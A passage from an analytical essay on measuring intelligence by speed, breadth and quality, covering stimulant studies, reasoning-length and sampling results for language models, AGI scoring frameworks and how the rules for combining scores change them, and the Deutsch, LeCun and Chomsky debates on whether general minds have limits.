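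Leaving out those games seems reasonable if the question is how well the men played when they had enough time. But the drugs affected which games ended because time ran out, so the exclusion alone can create a gain. Suppose a player scores 48 points in 100 games on a placebo and 48 in 100 games on a drug, with four losses on time on the placebo and eight on the drug. After the exclusion, the placebo score is 48 out of 96, or 50%, and the drug score is 48 out of 92, or 52%, so the drug appears to help even though it brought no extra points. Franke and colleagues found a similar benefit when they adjusted for the length of the games, but the drugs had also changed the length.

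The trial therefore gives good evidence that the drugs made players slower, but weaker evidence that they improved their moves. Mihailov and Savulescu note that the extra thinking time came mainly between moves 11 and 25, and interpret it as better control of the impulse to reply quickly rather than as deeper thought. The players were amateurs, and beginners often improve when a coach tells them to take their time. Professionals already take their time, so they might gain nothing from the drugs. A trial with much longer games would be a better test, because few players would run out of time and the researchers would have almost no games to exclude.

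### Response speed in machines

A machine's speed is easy to measure but harder to attribute to its cognitive ability. Burnell and colleagues recommend measuring response speed across all the tasks in their framework, because a correct answer may be useless if it comes late. A self-driving car has to identify a hazard before reaching it, and a system that fixes a programming error in one minute is more useful than one that takes six hours.

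Even so, they leave speed out of their list of ten cognitive faculties. Speed is partly cognitive, since a system with a better strategy needs fewer steps, but it also depends on the hardware and the network connection. If a company moves a chatbot to faster chips, users may get the same answers from the same model in half the time. An evaluator can separate the two by reporting both the time taken and how much text or computation the model needed to reach the answer.

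### Buying better answers with inference compute

Faster chips can also lead to better answers, because a developer can use the time saved to let a language model run for longer on a problem. The model does roughly the same amount of computation for each fragment of text it writes. A problem that takes twenty steps may need more computation than one fragment allows, but the model can write down the result of each step and use it in the next. It can also detect a mistake and try another approach.

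The Chinese company DeepSeek encouraged this by rewarding a model for correct answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training, while its written reasoning became much longer. The training also changed the model itself, so the longer reasoning can't account for all of the improvement.

In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of reasoning length. Whenever their model was about to stop reasoning, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue. Its score on the same competition rose from 50% to 57% with no change to its parameters, a gain of only two problems out of 30. The improvement levelled off after about six extensions, and forcing the model to continue too often could make it repeat itself in a loop.

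A developer can instead run many attempts at once and choose among them. DeepSeek's score rose from 71.0% to 86.7% when the model's final answer was the most common one in 64 attempts. With enough chips, the 64 attempts use 64 times as much compute but take about as long as one.

Parallel attempts help most when there is a way to recognise a correct answer. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is over 99%. A computer can pick out a program that passes a set of tests, but a vote among the attempts will usually miss a correct answer that appears in only five of the 100 if many of the others agree on the same mistake. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown and colleagues tested a model on a set of real programming problems with automatic tests, and it solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. Where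 no automatic check was available, the usual ways of choosing an answer stopped improving after a few hundred attempts.

Longer reasoning can even do harm. Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, gave models simple counting questions that contained irrelevant details, such as a probability. The longer Anthropic's Claude models reasoned, the more often these details distracted them. Hägele and colleagues (2026) found in *The Hot Mess of AI* that as models reasoned for longer, their errors varied more from one attempt to the next. Combining several attempts reduces errors that vary, but it can't correct a mistake that the model makes consistently.

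A chip that runs a model ten times faster can give the same answer in a tenth of the time, or a better answer in the original time if more reasoning still helps the model. Once more reasoning stops helping, the extra speed only shortens the wait.

### Speed and collective superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar distinction between faster minds and more minds in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence could do what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence would consist of many smaller minds, and people could improve it by adding more of them or organising them better. Bostrom's third form, quality superintelligence, could do intellectual work that people can't do in practice. He thought any of the three could eventually build the others, though a dog's mind might not achieve much no matter how much it was sped up.

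Computer components work about ten million times faster than neurons, according to figures from Bostrom's book repeated in *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes. But billions of neurons work at once, and nobody knows how many operations a computer needs to match them, so we can't conclude that a computer would think ten million times faster than a person.

The notes compare one faster mind with many minds working in parallel, using the example of searching for a fact on the internet. A person who worked ten times faster would find it in a tenth of the time. Ten people searching separately would find it only a little sooner than one, because they would repeat much of the same work and finish when the luckiest of them did. A group also spends time communicating. The notes conclude that a single fast mind could do anything a comparable group could, at least as well. This includes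 a group whose members know different things, because the fast mind could try the different approaches one after another.

This conclusion depends on the fast mind having the same knowledge as the whole group. A chemist who thinks a hundred times faster still doesn't know what a hundred lawyers know, though she would have much more time to learn it.

Readers of the notes also disagreed about what happens when more people work in science. One commenter estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and blamed poor organisation, since nobody can keep up with everything others publish. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easier discoveries. Either could explain such a fall, and the estimate itself depends heavily on which advances count as significant.

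### The bottleneck

Even a very fast mind has to wait for parts of a project that don't depend on thinking. Computer engineers calculate the effect with a formula named after Gene Amdahl:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on work that can be sped up, and s is how many times faster that work becomes. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, 90 of them for thinking and 10 for an experiment that can't be sped up. If the researcher thinks 100 times faster, the thinking takes 0.9 days and the project takes 10.9 days, so it finishes about 9 times sooner. Even if thinking took no time, the project would finish only 10 times sooner.

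The table compares this with a group of 100 ordinary minds, on the generous assumption that they lose no time in communicating.

| Who does the thinking | Thinking (days) | Experiment (days) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary mind | 90 | 10 | 1 |
| One mind, 10 times as fast | 9 | 10 | 5.3 |
| One mind, 100 times as fast | 0.9 | 10 | 9.2 |
| 100 minds, all the thinking divisible | 0.9 | 10 | 9.2 |
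| 100 minds, half the thinking divisible | 45.45 | 10 | 1.8 |
| 100 minds, none of it divisible | 90 | 10 | 1 |

The group matches the fast mind only if its members can divide all the thinking between them. They could divide the work of checking a long list of chemical compounds, because each compound can be tested without knowing the results for the others. In a mathematical proof, each step may depend on the one before, which would leave 99 of the minds with nothing to do until the other finished. They could each attempt the whole proof, which would make it more likely that one of them succeeded, but the first correct proof would still take about as long as a single mind needs to write it.

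The experiment won't always take 10 days. A researcher with the equivalent of months to think before each experiment might design one that takes five days, or find the answer in existing data. The formula can't predict this, because it assumes that the faster mind does the same work as before. Under that assumption, once thinking is 100 times faster, the experiment takes up 92% of the project, so halving its length would save five days, while doubling the speed of thought would save less than half a day.

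## Breadth: competence across many kinds of task

Breadth is the range of different kinds of task on which a mind is competent. A translator who learns bookkeeping gains breadth, even if she translates no faster or better than before. Thinking faster does not by itself add breadth, since a researcher who thinks 100 times faster still does only the kinds of work she could do before.

To measure breadth, an evaluator has to choose a list of kinds of task and a level of performance that counts as competent. Both choices involve judgement. For example, a translator of both French and Spanish will look broader if the list has a separate entry for each language than if it has one entry for translation.

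### Breadth and the general factor

Breadth is a property of one person or machine, whereas the general factor describes how the members of a group differ. Suppose 100 AI models all score between 85% and 95% on tests of law, medicine, programming, history and chemistry, and a model's score in one subject doesn't predict its scores in the others. Every model is broad, but the group has no general factor. Now suppose another 100 models score between 5% and 25% on the same tests, and the models that do better in one subject also do better in the others. This group has a strong general factor, but none of its models is competent in any of the five subjects.

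### The Levels of AGI grid

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rated AI systems separately on how well they perform and how many kinds of task they cover. Their grid has five levels of performance above "no AI".

| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
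| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than every person |

Skilled adults are people who have the relevant skill, so a tester would compare a system's English writing only with that of people fluent in English. Each level has a narrow category, for systems that do one task or a defined set of tasks, and a general category, for systems that do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The chess program Stockfish is a narrow system at the superhuman level, while the original ChatGPT was a general system at the emerging level. To qualify for a level, a general system has to reach it on most cognitive tasks, so it can still be weak in a few areas.

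Sources differ on where the grid places language models. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, they were at "Emerging AGI", and no public system had reached "Competent AGI". Krakauer describes them as "Competent" narrow AI. Both descriptions can be true of the same model, because a chatbot might match skilled adults at writing short essays but fall well below them on most other tasks.

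The grid doesn't specify which tasks make up "most cognitive tasks", so two evaluators could agree about everything a model can do and still put it at different levels.

### Ten domains with equal weight

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its test covers ten domains, worth 10 points each. The domains come from CHC theory, a hierarchy of human abilities that psychologists built from correlations between test scores.

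| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain how the Cold War ended | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
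| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Match a shape with a rotated copy | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy a passage quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

In August 2026, the project's website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Much newer models exist, so 57% is not an estimate for today's systems. The scores also depend partly on graders' judgement, because Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks instead of a fixed set of questions. They accept that different graders may reach different totals.

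A score of 100% is also more demanding than the definition suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that it represents someone who has mastered every tested area, not just someone with a college degree. Many well-educated adults would presumably score lower.

The total score depends heavily on which domains are included. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that one version of CHC theory has 16 broad abilities, and that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones. They left these out to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and moving parts. If an evaluator added six such domains with equal weight and GPT-5 scored zero on all of them, its total would fall from 57% to about 36%.

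Another evaluator might count fewer abilities. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) also bases a generality score on CHC theory, but leaves out memory and speed because it measures them separately. Memory and speed make up four of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains. Without those four domains, GPT-5 would score 46 out of 60, or about 77%.

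### Ten faculties and a sample of adults

Burnell and colleagues object that existing efforts don't cover the whole of human cognition and lack good comparisons with people. Their Google DeepMind framework, published in March 2026, includes eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the others.

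They propose a protocol with three stages.

1. Evaluators test the system on many tasks for each faculty. They keep the questions private, vary the difficulty and format, and have an independent party check the tasks and results.
2. They give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a large and demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.
3. For each faculty, they calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms, and plot the ten percentages as a profile.

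Burnell and colleagues don't average the percentages. In their view, a system that scores below the median on even one faculty has a significant weakness that is likely to cause trouble in at least some real situations. If a system scores above the median on all ten, they conclude that it can match at least half of the sample.

That conclusion underestimates such a system, because a person who is above the median on one faculty may be below it on another. If the ten scores were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. If the scores followed bell curves and every pair correlated at 0.5, which is near the typical figure for human tests, one person in 11 would be. The general factor therefore makes broad minds more common, but most people would still fall below the median on at least one faculty.

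Percentiles also have a ceiling. A system that remembers slightly more than anyone in the sample gets the same score as one that remembers a million times more, because both outperform 100% of the sample.

Burnell and colleagues published the framework with example profiles of hypothetical systems. Many of the tests it required didn't exist, and Google opened a competition with $200,000 in prizes to design them. In the announcement, Burnell and a colleague wrote that the gaps were largest for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, which make up half of the framework's list of abilities.

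### How the combining rule changes the result

A buyer or a government may still want a single number. Suppose one system scores 100 in five domains and 20 in the other five, while another scores 60 in all ten. The arithmetic mean, which adds the scores and divides by ten, is 60 for both. The geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the tenth root, is about 45 for the first system and 60 for the second. The harmonic mean, which divides ten by the sum of 1/score, is about 33 for the first and 60 for the second. Evaluators could also report the lowest score or count the domains that reach a set threshold.

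| Rule | Five domains at 100, five at 20 | Ten domains at 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 60 | 60 |
| Geometric mean | about 45 | 60 |
| Harmonic mean | about 33 | 60 |
| Minimum | 20 | 60 |
| Domains at 50 or above | 5 | 10 |
| Domains at 70 or above | 5 | 0 |

Each system's abilities are the same in every row, but the ranking depends on the rule. The two systems tie on the arithmetic mean, and the flat profile ranks higher under the next four rules. With a competence threshold of 70, the uneven system is competent in five domains and the flat one in none.

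Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, avoids choosing a single mean by using a family of them:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores in n domains, and p sets how much strong domains can make up for weak ones. The formula gives the arithmetic mean when p is 1 and the harmonic mean when p is −1. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the lowest score as p becomes very negative. Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1.

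| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Fourati's coherence measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 16% | 24% |

The 58% comes from an earlier version of Hendrycks and colleagues' scores. GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, so its geometric mean should also be zero, because a geometric mean multiplies the scores together. To prevent one zero from determining the result, Fourati replaces it with a floor of one millionth of full marks. With a floor of 1%, the geometric mean would be about 39% instead of 16%, although no test could easily distinguish the two floors. The 24% also depends on the floor, so it is much less exact than it looks.

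Fourati also calculates what would happen if GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 0% to 30% and nothing else changed. The arithmetic mean would rise by three points, and the geometric mean would rise from 16% to roughly 55%. He takes the large gains in his measures as a sign that small improvements in the weakest abilities can greatly increase overall coherence. But much of the rise in the geometric mean occurs because 30% replaces the tiny positive value, or floor, that was used in place of the zero score.

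### Whether to penalise weak domains

Fourati argues that weak domains should be penalised because mental abilities depend on one another. Poor working memory, for example, can limit reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine held back by its worst part, and concede that their average can mislead. A system that scored 90% overall but could not store memories would have a form of amnesia. They therefore recommend reporting the score for each domain as well as the total.

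Fourati adds that his lower figures are closer to results on hard reasoning tests. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on ARC-AGI-2, and GPT-4 scored about 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. This is weak support for his figures, because scores depend on how hard a benchmark's designers made the questions, and an easier benchmark would have matched the arithmetic means just as well.

A strict rule also makes the score very sensitive to how finely the evaluator divides the list. Within auditory processing, GPT-5 got full marks for speech recognition and two-thirds for its voice, but zero for phonetics, rhythm and musical judgement. Hendrycks and colleagues' weighting gives it 60% for the domain. When Fourati applies a geometric mean inside the domain, the score falls almost to zero. He concludes that the published scores are inflated, but it is equally reasonable to conclude that almost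 any mind will get a zero somewhere if the list is long enough.

The minimum rule would also give a profoundly deaf mathematician zero for general intelligence if she scored zero on auditory processing, even though her deafness needn't limit her reasoning. Loss of long-term memory, by contrast, would interfere with almost any project that lasts more than a day. A heavy penalty is therefore reasonable for a weakness that holds back other abilities, but researchers have to find out which weaknesses do that, because choosing a value of p doesn't identify them.

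### Savants and uneven machines

A savant has an extraordinary skill, often in music, drawing, memory or calculation, alongside a developmental condition or brain injury. Kim Peek, who helped inspire the film *Rain Man*, memorised thousands of books but needed his father's help with everyday tasks.

Peek's breadth is low because of the many ordinary tasks he couldn't do, not because of his memory. If a person scores 60 in each of ten domains and then improves to 100 in one, the arithmetic mean rises to 64, the geometric mean rises to about 63 and the minimum stays at 60. None of these measures falls when one score rises, so a savant whose other abilities are ordinary is at least as broad as an ordinary person.

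In 2025 GPT-5 had a similarly uneven profile. It earned full marks for calculus but none for visual reasoning, which includes mentally rotating shapes, and none for storing what a user had told it the day before. Such unevenness is misleading because people are used to judging each other. Someone who can do calculus can almost always remember a short shopping list, so an employer rarely checks. The same inference may be wrong for a savant or an AI model. The strong correlations among AI benchmarks don't justify the inference, since most of those benchmarks are text-based and few test memory from one day to the next.

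Developers can work around some of a model's weaknesses by putting a long record of earlier work into its prompt to replace memory storage, or by letting it search the web for facts it can't reliably retrieve. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality. They argue that rereading a long record takes a lot of computation and won't work for jobs that build up context over weeks. Burnell and colleagues assess what a system accomplishes, however it does so. Under that approach, researchers can test whether a contortion adds breadth by giving the system a job that takes weeks and seeing whether the record is enough.

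In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd considers whether to use the term "AGI" for systems that are superhuman in some ways and subhuman in others. He thinks calling Claude Opus 4.6 an AGI would highlight how much more general it is than older systems, but would also confuse people, because they most often use the term for an AI that is better than skilled humans at most cognitive tasks.

### The argument that no mind is general

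The AI researcher Yann LeCun rejects the idea of general intelligence. In December 2025, when he was about to leave Meta, he said on a podcast that human intelligence is highly specialised and that its generality is "simply an illusion", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He later developed the argument with three co-authors in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They reason roughly as follows.

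1. A general mind would be able to do, or learn to do, any task at all.
2. No mind with limited resources can do that.
3. Human minds have limited time, memory and attention.
4. Therefore human minds are not general, and people think otherwise only because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

Some of the support for the claim about limited minds comes from the no-free-lunch theorem, which shows that no learning method is best for every problem. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves a version by counting. A hidden rule turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. A learner sees that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11, and has to predict what 0 gives.

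Most people would say 0. But the other 16 numbers could each give any of 19 results, so 19^16 rules fit the observations, and 19^15 of them produce each possible answer for 0. If all the rules are equally likely, every method of prediction has one chance in 19 of being right. Experience with earlier problems doesn't help, because deciding what kind of rule to expect next is another prediction of the same sort.

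The theorem treats all rules as equally likely, and most of them have no pattern. In response to a similar argument about science, *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (2026) says that natural laws give real problems structure, so some strategies are better than others. Ebtekar and colleagues add that a learner can't derive this assumption from data alone and needs some bias to begin with. They propose favouring predictions that a short program could make using all the information the learner already has. They prove that another method can do substantially better only if it contains extra information about the answers.

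Their ideal learner needs unlimited computation, so nobody can build it. Still, the result weakens the argument that the theorem implies specialisation. For any given problem, some method will beat the ideal learner, but only by starting with part of the answer, so losing to it hardly shows that the ideal learner is narrow.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system with finite energy should do better by concentrating on a few tasks, because if it divides its energy among infinitely many, the share for each approaches zero. This assumes that the tasks have nothing in common. There are infinitely many addition problems, but a child who learns one method can solve any of them that she has time and paper for. The argument applies to a system that must learn every task separately, but it doesn't show how much different tasks have in common.

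Their evidence about people comes mainly from chess. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human player ever, yet ordinary computers beat him easily, so Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that he is good only by human standards. LeCun attributes this to people's limited memory for exploring possible moves. But these facts concern how well people play. Carlsen can learn the game, plan and defeat almost anyone, so he would count as competent unless the standard were the best machine. By that standard, people would not be competent at anything a machine does better, and the test would no longer measure breadth.

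Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder, he accepted the practical point of the no-free-lunch theorem, that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but argued that a general system can in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He compared brains and large AI models to Turing machines, idealised computers that can run any program. He also thought it remarkable that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess at all.

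Hassabis's distinction is useful, but the Turing machine is a poor basis for it. A laptop with enough memory can also run any program, but without software it has no general intelligence. Learning requires discovering the right program, which is much harder than running it. His point about chess is better evidence, because it concerns what people have learned and invented far outside the conditions in which they evolved. In an interview with CMSWire, he said that "general" means being able to acquire new knowledge in any domain. Fortune (2026) reported in January that he called current AI "nowhere near" human-level AGI.

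Goldfeder and colleagues respond that even if brains are approximately Turing machines, real people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. This is true, but nobody would call most of those problems tasks. One example is sorting every 10-by-10 grid of black and white dots into two piles. There are about 10^30 grids, and a typical sorting rule has no pattern, so the only way to state it is to list the correct pile for each grid. No mind or computer could store that list, so failing at such problems doesn't distinguish people from any other possible mind.

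The argument therefore rules out universal intelligence, but breadth can still be a matter of degree. A person can be far broader than a chess program even though both fail at nearly all conceivable problems. Goldfeder and colleagues would say that "general" is still the wrong word, and that a field should name its goal accurately. They prefer "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to outperform people at anything important that people do, and could also do useful things that people can't. They would measure it by how quickly it adapts to new tasks. An evaluator would still have to decide which tasks are important, which takes the same kind of judgement as choosing ten domains.

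## Quality: better thinking at equal speed

Quality is how good a mind's results are when time, knowledge and tools are equal. Suppose a translator spends the same hours on a contract as she did last year, with the same dictionary and no new knowledge of law, and makes fewer mistakes. Her thinking has improved in quality, but not in speed or in the range of tasks she can do. People also use the word for much larger differences, such as the one between a person and a dog.

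### Three meanings of higher quality

Someone who claims that one mind thinks better than another may mean any of three things, and each needs different evidence.

| Meaning | What the better mind can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Better answers | Get better results in the same time with the same knowledge | Two doctors read the same notes for ten minutes, and one is right more often |
| Practical reach | Solve problems that the other mind wouldn't solve in any practical time | A mathematician proves a theorem that most students wouldn't prove in a lifetime |
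| Absolute reach | Have thoughts that the other mind could never have | A child learns what a prime number is, which a rat presumably never could |

Problems beyond a lesser mind's practical reach are easy to confuse with those beyond its absolute reach, because an observer sees it fail at both. On the ability curve, the chance of success shrinks as problems get harder but never reaches zero. A student has about one chance in 22,000 per attempt of solving a problem 10 units above her ability. At one independent attempt a day, she would need about 60 years on average, while someone equally able making 1,000 attempts a day would need about three weeks. A problem is beyond the student's absolute reach only if her chance of solving it is exactly zero, which no number of failures can prove.

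### Bostrom's quality superintelligence

Bostrom distinguished quality superintelligence from the speed and collective forms, defining it as a system "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter", as quoted in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018). The definition leaves open what makes a mind qualitatively smarter. According to the reading-group notes in *Superintelligence 5*, such a system needn't be better or faster than people at the things they can already do. Bostrom compared the difference between such a system and people to the difference between people and other animals, or between people who have a particular mental capacity and people who lack it.

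The notes summarise its advantage as doing tasks that people can't do "in practice". If Bostrom meant that, his definition requires only practical reach. A machine that worked at human speed and solved in a year problems that would take people 10,000 years would qualify, even if people could eventually solve them. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) shortens his definition to "does what humans can't", which suggests absolute reach. A critic could object to that version by arguing that people can in principle think anything, but the objection wouldn't apply to the practical version.

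Bostrom also distinguished a mind's direct reach, which is what it can do itself, from its indirect reach, which includes what it could do by first building another kind of mind. He expected each form of superintelligence to be able to build the others, so all three would have the same indirect reach. But a mind that builds another may still be unable to think the other's thoughts, just as a physicist's parents may never be able to follow her work.

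### Effort and quality in the knapsack trial

Even modest claims about better answers are hard to test, because people can also get better results by trying harder. A stimulant might improve a student's essay by sharpening her thinking or just by making her work longer. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, separated these effects with the knapsack problem, in which a player looks for the most valuable combination of items that stays within a weight limit.

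The obvious method, which computer scientists call greedy, is to keep adding whichever item has the most value per kilogram and still fits. Suppose the limit is 10 kg and the items are a 6 kg lamp worth $9, a 5 kg radio worth $7 and a 5 kg clock worth $6. The greedy method selects the lamp, which leaves no room for anything else, although the radio and clock would fit together and are worth $13. Bowman and colleagues rated the difficulty of a puzzle by the number of items a player has to choose correctly before the greedy method finds the rest. Their puzzles ranged in difficulty from 0 to 4.

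Forty healthy volunteers aged 18 to 35 each came to four sessions, at least a week apart. They took a placebo in one session and a different stimulant in each of the others, in random order. The trial was double-blind, and the capsules looked identical. Ninety minutes after the dose, the volunteers attempted eight puzzles of 10 or 12 items, twice each. The screen showed the total weight and value so far, which reduced the strain on memory and arithmetic. Each attempt had a four-minute limit, but only about 1% reached it, so time pressure was much less of a problem than in the chess trial.

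The volunteers found the best combination in 50.3% of attempts. The drugs didn't significantly change their chance of finding it, but they made the volunteers work longer and move more items in and out of the knapsack.

| Drug and dose | Extra time per attempt | Extra moves per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Methylphenidate, 30 mg | 29.1 seconds | 6.1 |
| Dextroamphetamine, 15 mg | 18.8 seconds | 7.2 |
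| Modafinil, 200 mg | 9.1 seconds (not significant) | 1.9 (not significant) |

On methylphenidate, the volunteers spent almost as long on the easiest puzzles as they did on the hardest ones with the placebo. Despite the extra work, the knapsacks they submitted on the drugs were worth less than those with the placebo. The difference was statistically significant but apparently very small. If the estimate of −0.003 is a fraction of the best possible value, the loss was about 0.3 percentage points.

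Bowman and colleagues measured the quality of effort as the average value gained per move. It fell on all three drugs, by about as much as if the puzzles had been 1.5 points harder on the difficulty scale. Part of this fall is simply a result of dividing by more moves. A player who reaches 90% of the best value in 15 moves gains 6 percentage points per move, while one who takes 20 moves gains 4.5, even if the extra moves were sensible checks. Each player's first full knapsack is better evidence, because it came before most of the checking. It shared fewer items with the best solution when players were on the drugs, which suggests a less systematic start, although the average difference was less than a fifth of an item.

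Players who gained more value per move than average on the placebo tended to fall below average on each drug, while below-average players tended to rise above it. Bowman and colleagues think the strong players' choices became more random, while the weak players benefited from spending more time. Regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good or bad scores to be closer to average on another occasion, would by itself bring strong players back towards the average but not below it. Bowman and colleagues instead rule it out because the order of the sessions was random, but random order doesn't prevent regression.

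The reversal also calls for caution because it comes from a statistical model that estimates each person's average level separately from their response to each drug. If the reported correlations are with the response, they show that the drugs harmed strong players most, but not that strong and weak players changed places.

The trial also tested only single doses, at the high end of what doctors prescribe, in a small group of healthy young adults, so it can't show the effects of regular use or lower doses. All eight puzzles were of one type, in which random exploration doesn't work well. Bowman and colleagues note that the same drugs have slightly improved performance on tasks that involve chance, where random exploration can be a good strategy. The volunteers' results on standard tests, such as reaction time and working memory, didn't predict how the drugs would affect their performance on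 the puzzles.

### Whether speed can replace quality

The volunteers put in at most half a minute of extra effort per attempt. A mind that ran a million times faster could put in centuries of extra effort, and might make up for poor thinking that way. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge doubted it. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) called a human-like mind that merely runs fast "weak superhumanity", and thought that "strong superhumanity" would be profoundly different. He asked whether a dog's mind, sped up enormously, would gain any human insight from even a thousand years of a dog's life. At a million times normal speed, those thousand years would take less than nine hours.

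Vinge still thought that speed could be powerful. He imagined a person locked in her home by captors who think a million times more slowly than she does. He was sure that over years of her own time she would work out how to escape. Speed helps her because she could solve the problem anyway, given long enough. It lets her solve more problems in practice, but not problems she could never solve however long she had. The dog is supposed to have neither the insight nor any way of getting to it, so speed would not help.

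The example is persuasive, but it rests on intuition. Vinge also mentions natural selection, which involves no thought. Over billions of years it has produced eyes, wings and human brains, because it keeps generating variations and the successful ones survive. Crude methods can therefore substitute for better thinking if they keep producing new possibilities and preserve the ones that work. But a dog has no writing and hardly any way to build on what it has tried, so it might achieve little more in a thousand years than in ten.

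Speed and quality are also hard to tell apart from outside, as *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) explains. If a mind and its surroundings speed up equally, they interact just as before. If only the mind speeds up, it can think for longer before each decision, so its decisions usually improve. A chess player who thought ten times faster would play better moves on the same clock, and a spectator couldn't tell from her moves whether she was thinking faster or better. One test would be to give her opponent ten times as long. If the opponent then played equally well, the difference was speed.

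### The universality argument

Extra time might never be enough to solve some problems, though the physicist David Deutsch denies that this is true of people. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he claims that people can understand anything that can be explained. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, reproduces the main passages.

1. All thinking is computation.
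2. A person with enough time and paper can carry out any computation.
3. Therefore no thought is beyond people in principle.

Deutsch stated the first premise on Conversations with Tyler (2021), where he told the economist Tyler Cowen that there was nothing to him except the program running in his brain. He also claims to have proved in the 1980s, using quantum theory, that a universal computer could simulate any physical object, including a brain. The second premise comes from Alan Turing, who showed in 1936 that a machine can run any program by following a few simple rules for reading and writing symbols, which a person can also follow with a pencil.

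Deutsch uses the argument against the astronomer Martin Rees, who speculated that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replies that if people lack only speed or memory, computers can supply it. If they lack something that no computer could supply, he argues, Rees must think that part of the world has no explanation, which Deutsch considers equivalent to believing in the supernatural.

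A common objection is that following steps isn't the same as understanding. In John Searle's thought experiment of the Chinese room, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. The same argument applies to a language model. One with 100 billion parameters needs roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions to produce a fragment of text. A person doing one per second on paper, without sleeping, would need more than 6,000 years for each fragment, and could finish without any idea of what the text was about. Any understanding would have to belong to the person and the written calculations together, and there may be none.

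Deutsch's defenders answer that he never equated computing with understanding. He calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they can create explanations as well as follow rules. This meets the objection, but the second premise is then no longer enough. The argument also needs the premise that a mind able to create some explanations can create any. Deutsch is more cautious about this premise. He guesses that human abilities arrived in one jump to universality, and says that little is known about how.

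His evidence comes from animals. Richard Byrne watched wild gorillas that had learned a sequence of hand movements for getting at food. Gorillas with a disabled thumb kept making a movement that no longer had any effect, apparently because they didn't know what it was for. Cowen replied that people also repeat useless actions, such as borrowing at high interest rates. Deutsch answered that a person has an explanation for doing so, even if it is a stupid one. This may show a sharp difference between people and gorillas, but it can't rule out a mind that differs as sharply from ours.

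Critics also object that people, unlike Turing's machine with its unlimited tape, have brains of a fixed size and eventually die. Supporters reply that people can make more paper or build more computers whenever they need them. Cowen doubted that he could ever understand the distribution of prime numbers, or even the market for copper. Deutsch agreed that nobody understands anything fully, and said he was claiming only that there is no point at which understanding has to stop improving. That claim is coherent for absolute reach, but it doesn't help with practical reach, since a thought that takes 6,000 years to complete is of no use to anyone alive today.

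### The case for fixed limits

The linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Colin McGinn think human minds have fixed limits. In *Reflections on Language* (1975), Chomsky separates problems, which people may be able to solve, from mysteries, which lie outside the abilities that human biology provides. He compares people to rats, which can learn complicated mazes but not one that requires a turn at every prime-numbered fork. The same biology that lets a child learn a language easily may make some ideas impossible to form.

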